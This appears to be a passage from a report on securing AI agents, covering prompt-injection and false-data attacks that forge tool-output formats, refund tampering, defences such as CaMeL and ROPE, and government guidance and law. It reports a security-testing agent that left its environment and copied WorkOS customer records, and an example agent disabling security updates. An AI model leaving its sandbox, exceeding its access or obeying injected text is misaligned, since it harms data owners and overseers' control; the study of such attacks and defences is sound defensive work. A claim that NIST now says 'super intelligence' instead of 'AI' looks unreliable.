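Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

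Bob's request needs all three, because the assistant reads his mail, opens a private document and sends it out. The user could approve the final message, or could read the mail and type in the title and address so that the assistant never processes Bob's text. The second option is safer but leaves the user doing much of the work.

The rule is a useful first check, though a diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) goes too far by labelling every pair of properties "Safe". Cline's issue-sorting agent had almost no direct access to secrets, so a developer applying the rule would have had to recognise the shared cache as a sensitive system.

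### False data inside an approved plan

An attacker who can't add a step may still corrupt the information that the existing steps use. Choi and colleagues did this by imitating the format in which tools return data. A mail program, for example, might give the model a list of messages, each with a sender and a body. The attacker writes a message whose body contains what looks like a second message from someone the user trusts. The model may treat this as two messages, though ordinary software would treat it as one.

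The imitation doesn't have to be exact. When GPT-5.2 read data in JSON, a common data format, such attacks worked 38.8 per cent of the time even when the imitation used dollar signs instead of quotation marks. In Bob's case, the plan above gives some protection because the mail program itself looks up messages by sender. If the plan instead fetched all recent mail and let the quarantined model find Bob's, a stranger could forge a message from Bob inside their own email.

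Choi and colleagues tried 108 false-data attacks on GPT-5.2 agents in AgentDojo:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter | 50.0% | Not compared here |
| Random codes added to the names of data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% | Not compared here |
| CaMeL, normal setting | 23.1% | Not compared here |
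| Progent, which limits tool calls with rules for each task | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strictest setting | 0% | 36.5% |

The filter detected none of the attacks because they contained no suspicious instructions. Because of a programming error, CaMeL's normal setting did little better than having no policies. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's answer, the value lost its "untrusted" label, so the policies let it through. Choi and colleagues reported the error to CaMeL's developers. The strictest setting also labels values that untrusted data affected indirectly, by deciding which part of the plan ran. It stopped every attack but left nearly two-thirds of the ordinary tasks unfinished.

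In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that tamper with the user's own task. In one, a customer service agent has to settle a refund using the shop's order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer's evidence includes a claim that policy adds a repair cost, for a total of $1,074.99. The agent is supposed to pay a refund, so a rule about which tools it may use won't stop it from paying the wrong amount.

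The researchers count text as an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. By this definition, Bob may say where he wants the document sent. If he also claims in his email that the legal department has cleared him to see the confidential version, the agent should check with the legal department.

Across 90 cases and five models, tampering succeeded 17.0 per cent of the time with no defence and 1.3 per cent with CaMeL. But agents using CaMeL completed only 13.3 per cent of the ordinary tasks, against 95.3 per cent without it. Some of its apparent security may therefore come from leaving tasks undone, since an agent that doesn't issue refunds can't be tricked into issuing a wrong one. With a defence that removed suspected injections from the text, 6.6 per cent of the attacks succeeded and agents completed 98.0 per cent of the tasks. Many companies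 would prefer that result for small refunds, though probably not for large bank transfers.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen have a similar problem. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL for these agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The privileged model had to plan for pop-ups and error messages it could not see, so its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. The protected agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan already included closing such notices, so an agent following it could click the advertisement and open the attacker's site.

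### Who writes the policies

CaMeL's designers acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain its policies. Willison is nervous about giving this job to ordinary users, because after two decades working on application security he still finds Amazon's cloud permissions system confusing. A company could write the policies for its staff, but no fixed rule will suit every request. Banning the system from sending files to addresses found in emails would block Bob's request, but always letting it send them would help an attacker.

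*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) sets the rule separately for each request. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model determines from the user's request where each sensitive value may come from. In the example with Bob, it could require the address to appear in a message from Bob. Ordinary software then checks the sender using the mail system's authentication, so a stranger who signs as Bob fails the check. The user doesn't have to approve Bob's new address, because the request gave Bob the authority to supply it.

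On the AgentDyn benchmark, ROPE reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against a GPT-4o-mini agent from 49.6 to 0.3 per cent. The agent completed 36.7 per cent of ordinary tasks with ROPE, compared with 46.7 per cent without a defence. That loss is much smaller than CaMeL's in the AgentDojo reruns. ROPE assumes that nobody can forge an authenticated sender, so a criminal who has taken over Bob's real account could still supply a false address.

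Xiang and colleagues, mostly at the chip company NVIDIA, doubt that fixed rules can cover everything. When an agent is fixing a bug, for example, nobody can know in advance which files it will need. They would let a model judge some changes to the plan, provided the model sees only a narrow, structured description of the change and none of the raw outside text. When the user's wishes are unclear, they would have the system ask the user.

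### When users approve everything

Most of these designs eventually rely on a person's approval, which browser makers already use for purchases and messages. But people who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing message while tired from jet lag.

Even an attentive person may not have enough information. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a draft email can contain stolen data in characters that don't appear on screen, and that checking a message is harder when a voice assistant reads it aloud. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, Claude in Chrome requested permission to click without specifying the button or the reason. Three coding agents showed the user their reasons for running a command, but these repeated the attacker's false claim that a project maintainer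 had recommended it. A separate checking model referred 14 of the 108 false-data attacks to a person, but gave an unrelated reason for 13 of them.

CaMeL's labels could make user approval more useful. For Bob's document, the assistant could tell the user that the address came from today's mail and that the user had never written to it. This would give the user something specific to check, perhaps by phoning Bob. A policy that lets routine messages through without approval would also leave the user fewer requests to read.

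### Use in current products

Some current products use parts of this approach. Google's design for Chrome keeps untrusted page content away from the components that check the agent's actions, but Chrome's planning model, unlike CaMeL's, still reads that content. OpenAI's Atlas browser gave buttons and links random codes, which defeated a false-data attack that worked on Claude in Chrome. *Agent security in the enterprise*, OpenAI's August 2026 guide for companies, advises security teams to check whom an agent is acting for and keep its tasks within permitted bounds. It is unclear whether any widely used assistant runs the full CaMeL design.

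## Careful Adoption: what governments ask of organisations that deploy agents

Most organisations buy their AI agents instead of designing them, so their main decisions are what to connect an agent to and who supervises it. On 1 May 2026 six government cybersecurity agencies published advice on those decisions, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote the guide with Britain's NCSC, its counterparts in Canada and New Zealand, and two American agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The guide is voluntary, and most laws written specifically for AI either apply to other companies or have not yet taken effect.

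### Starting with low-risk tasks

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since a simpler program might do it or the organisation might be able to drop it. Until security practices and standards mature, they say, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" before efficiency.

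Reversibility means being able to undo what an agent has done. A person can delete a bad email that an agent has drafted but can't recall one it has sent. Containment limits how far a failure spreads, for example by keeping a customer service agent away from the billing system. Containment matters more for data leaks, because restoring an agent's earlier settings doesn't retrieve leaked data.

The agencies do not define a low-risk task, but they recommend classifying each of an agent's actions by its likelihood, potential impact and reversibility. An organisation has to judge the risk by what the agent can access, because a task that sounds harmless can still be risky. Cline's agent for sorting bug reports, for example, could run commands on a computer that shared a cache with the release process.

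The agencies also leave unclear how long the restriction should last. Their introduction sets no time limit, but they recommend controls for high-stakes actions and advise extending an agent's access in phases. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), interprets this as advice to start with lower-risk tasks and expand only as controls mature.

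### Five kinds of risk

The agencies group the risks into five categories. The examples below are theirs.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings, when it needs only those of the user who asked |
| Design and configuration | A support agent checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who has broken into its scheduling add-on can then use account functions that should need a fresh check |
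| Behaviour | An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | Several agents keep passing unclear tasks to one another until the system is overloaded. One then picks a malicious tool, which spreads false information to the rest |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and their scattered logs don't show which one caused it |

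The agencies give prompt injection no category of its own. They describe it as a weakness that agents inherit from language models, and mention it again under behaviour. The categories also overlap. In another example under behaviour, an employee outside the IT group asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. This is a confused deputy problem, so it belongs equally under privilege.

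An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. In October 2026, a researcher was running security tests with ARTEX, the AI-driven tool that also appeared in the Dragos study, when the agent left its test environment. It copied customer records from WorkOS, a company that sells login and access-control software. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, the agent reached an internal sales tool through the public internet and got in with a predictable credential meant for development. The agent first got access on 25 October, but WorkOS didn't notice until 30 October, after the agent had finished copying records in bulk. The records included contact details and excerpts from support conversations. Either better containment by the researcher or ordinary security at WorkOS would have prevented this.

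### The procurement agent, step by step

In the agencies' main example of privilege risk, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. An attacker breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs record these as the actions of a trusted agent, which delays detection.

The table matches each step with controls from elsewhere in the guide and adds a check that an auditor could make.

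| Step | Recommended control | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts | Give it only the access its task requires | Compare its permissions with its approved tasks |
| The organisation reviews those permissions only at launch | Check authorisation at every request | Withdraw a permission and see whether the agent can still use it |
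| Other agents come to trust its output | Authenticate messages between agents and validate outputs | Send a forged message and a false result in a test system |
| An attacker breaks into a connected tool | Allow only approved tools and versions, and verify them regularly | Compare the approved list with what is installed |
| The attacker changes contracts and approves payments | Require a person's approval for high-impact actions | Try to make a test payment without approval |
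| The logs look normal | Give each agent its own identity, record its tool use and watch for unusual behaviour | Trace a payment back to the original request, then stage an unusual one |

The agencies do not explain how the attacker broke into the tool. The attacker might have exploited an ordinary software flaw or poisoned a tool description, but narrow permissions and human approval of payments would help in either case. If the agent could only prepare payments, the attacker would also have to deceive the person approving them. That person should check each payment against the supplier's bank details on file instead of relying on the agent's explanation.

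For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend requiring both agreement among several agents and a person's approval. Agreement among agents may add little protection against prompt injection if they all run on the same model and read the same text.

Under the agencies' main rule, which limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, the organisation should not have let the agent approve payments. Matching invoices to orders would have been a better first task.

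### What an auditor can check

The guide contains more than 100 recommendations and does not rank them. Many concern settings or records that an auditor can inspect. For example, an auditor could compare the organisation's register of agents with the agents actually running, look for keys that never expire, and check that agents cannot edit their own logs. Many organisations lack the records needed for these checks. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observes in *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* that many organisations list their uses of AI, but far fewer record which agents are running and which credentials and tools they use.

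Other recommendations do little more than encourage good practice. The agencies want agents to "consider the trust level of data sources" and developers to ensure that a system "correctly interprets intent before execution". These are reasonable aims, but the agencies set no threshold for meeting them, and nobody knows how to make a language model do either reliably. The advice to build AI literacy or strengthen collaboration is also so general that almost any organisation could claim to follow it.

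An audit can show that an organisation has limited an agent's access, but it provides much weaker evidence that the agent will resist deception. An auditor can confirm that the organisation has installed an injection filter, but Nasr and colleagues got past every filter they tested. A useful audit would therefore include attacks designed for that particular system. The agencies acknowledge that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security.

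### The European standard

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, is a more precise European document. The standards organisation ETSI published it as the specification TS 104 223 in April 2025 and adopted it as a European Standard that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standard.

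The standard separates requirements, which use "shall", from recommendations, which use "should". An organisation that deploys an AI system counts as a "System Operator". It must limit the AI system's permissions on other systems to those its function requires, and assess the risk of those permissions. It must also keep an inventory, test the system before deployment, plan for incidents, and log what the system and its users do.

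An auditor can check these requirements more easily than most of the joint guide, and ETSI has a companion document on assessing conformity. But the requirements leave gaps where a measure is recommended ("should") rather than required ("shall"). Operators must keep logs but are only advised to analyse them, so an organisation could meet both provisions without anyone reading the logs. Using independent security testers is also only recommended.

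Even the "shall" requirements bind only organisations that choose to follow the standard or agree to do so in a contract. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes the standard as positioned to support the EU AI Act's cybersecurity provisions. However, the standard's entry in Estonia's standards catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation. This suggests that following the standard does not yet give a company a legal presumption that it complies with the Act.

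### European laws and their dates

The AI Act's main cybersecurity duty applies to systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must resist outsiders who try to change their use or output by exploiting weaknesses, which would cover prompt injection. The provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, must do most of the work. An organisation that deploys a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign people to oversee it.

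These duties have not yet begun. The law firm Cooley reports that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason was to ensure that companies had the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties applied.

| EU law | Who has the main duties | What applies | Date |
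|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Providers, with some duties for deployers | Rules for standalone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| | | Rules for high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products that contain software, and of software itself | Reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| | | Most other requirements | 11 December 2027 |

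Many agents will never count as high-risk under the Act. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, explains that the 2027 date applies to systems listed in Annex III. That list includes recruitment, so it would cover a model that scores job applications, like the one in David C's CV example. It does not include a general office assistant that reads an employee's mail, although EchoLeak showed how much such an assistant could expose.

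The Cyber Resilience Act covers more of these products because it applies to most commercial software that people install, whether or not it uses AI. It lists browsers as important products, which can face stricter checks. But its duties fall mainly on manufacturers, so a company that gives a well-made agent too much access would not usually breach it.

Older laws already apply to organisations that deploy agents. Under EU data protection law, an organisation must protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk. It must also report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. These duties are the same whether the data leaks through an AI assistant or a stolen laptop.

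### What the United States has

American state laws on frontier AI mostly apply to companies that develop the largest models. California's SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also targets large developers. These laws do not cover a bank or software company that connects another company's model to its customers' accounts, because it has not trained a frontier model.

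They also focus on much larger harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A leak of one company's mail would fall far below that threshold. General laws on consumer protection and data breaches still apply to the company that deployed the agent.

At the federal level, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing voluntary guidance on agents. It recently began using "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" in many documents. CADE's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems* reports that NIST asked the public in January 2026 how to develop and deploy agents securely. The law firm Pillsbury describes a wider NIST initiative covering agents' identities, security controls and ability to work together. Booth's *Design Tenets for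 Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) continues a NIST series on how agents prove their identity and permissions.

Much of this work is unfinished. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agentic systems, with comments open until 18 December. It is also adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, for AI. An August 2025 concept paper (NIST, 2025) proposed versions for single agents and groups of agents, among other uses, and in early 2026 NIST was collecting comments on an outline for predictive AI. Because US federal agencies must select their controls from SP 800-53, these versions could eventually have more force than the other guidance.

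In October NIST, the NSA and CISA also published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten practices for handling agents that act outside their instructions. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments, but notes that it is voluntary. Like the joint guide, *Key Practices* recommends least privilege. It also recommends limiting an agent's network access to an approved list where possible, which could have kept the researcher's agent away from WorkOS.

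The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, which appears to fit the WorkOS case. If an agent obeys a prompt injection, NIST, NSA and CISA count the action as "instructed" and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. Organisations still have to handle it as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, so their plans need to cover both kinds of incident.

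### Who pays when an agent obeys a stranger

If a company's agent sends money to a stranger because of an instruction in an email, the stranger is liable but may be impossible to find. The company, its customer and the agent's vendor may then dispute who bears the loss. The laws described above have no specific rule for prompt injection, so a court would probably have to apply general rules on contracts, negligence and defective products.

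A company that deploys an agent is unlikely to escape responsibility by blaming it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong advice from its chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Neither the ruling nor the law settles who is liable when a third party has deceived the agent. The company could still argue that it took reasonable care or could not have foreseen the attack.

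The joint guide could make that argument harder. Although the guide is voluntary, a claimant could use it as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done, and it describes how a compromised procurement agent could approve payments. A company that followed the guide could use it in its defence. The agencies say that the guide is not legal advice and accept no liability for losses from relying on it.

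The company might try to recover its loss from the vendor, depending on their contract. Lowenstein Sandler treats agent risk as a matter for contracts and suppliers as well as internal controls. Before connecting the agent, a customer could, for example, ask for prompt notice of security flaws, access to logs and a clear division of losses.

Individuals in the EU will have another route to compensation under a revised directive on product liability, which counts software as a product if a company places it on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent, and the manufacturer's liability will not be reduced because an outsider contributed to the harm. Somebody whose defective agent followed instructions on a malicious web page and deleted their family photos might therefore have a claim. The directive does not cover a company's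 losses or money paid to a fraudster.

European banks generally have to refund payments that a customer did not authorise. But if a customer has given an agent standing permission to pay, and a stranger's email misleads the agent into making a payment, the bank could argue that the customer authorised it.

### Too cautious or too weak

An industry objection to the guide is that it would slow useful adoption. If agents may handle only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, companies cannot use them for much of the work that makes them valuable, such as fixing code or dealing with customers' accounts. Pillsbury says businesses are already moving from experimenting with agents to using them in production. The guide also makes more than 100 recommendations without ranking them, which is a heavy burden for a small company, and the UK survey suggests that many businesses lack even basic AI security measures.

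This objection is strongest when every control is applied to every agent. An agent that searches public documents and cannot send anything out does not need cryptographic proof of identity before each action. But a company gives up little by restricting agents' tasks where a simpler program would work, and it can relax the restriction as it learns how an agent behaves. The delay is easier to justify when an agent would have access to payments or everyone's mail, because a mistake may be irreversible.

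The opposite objection is that voluntary guidance changes little, because a company in a hurry to deploy an agent can ignore the guide. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The October practices include coordinating with affected parties, but victims cannot enforce this. WorkOS learned whose agent had taken its records because the researcher came forward after the company announced the incident.

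Voluntary guidance can later become a requirement. EN 304 223 builds partly on a voluntary British code of practice, and a customer can now require a supplier to meet the standard. Public bodies and insurers could also require parts of the joint guide, but only those an auditor can check, such as an agent's permissions and whether it can make a payment without approval.
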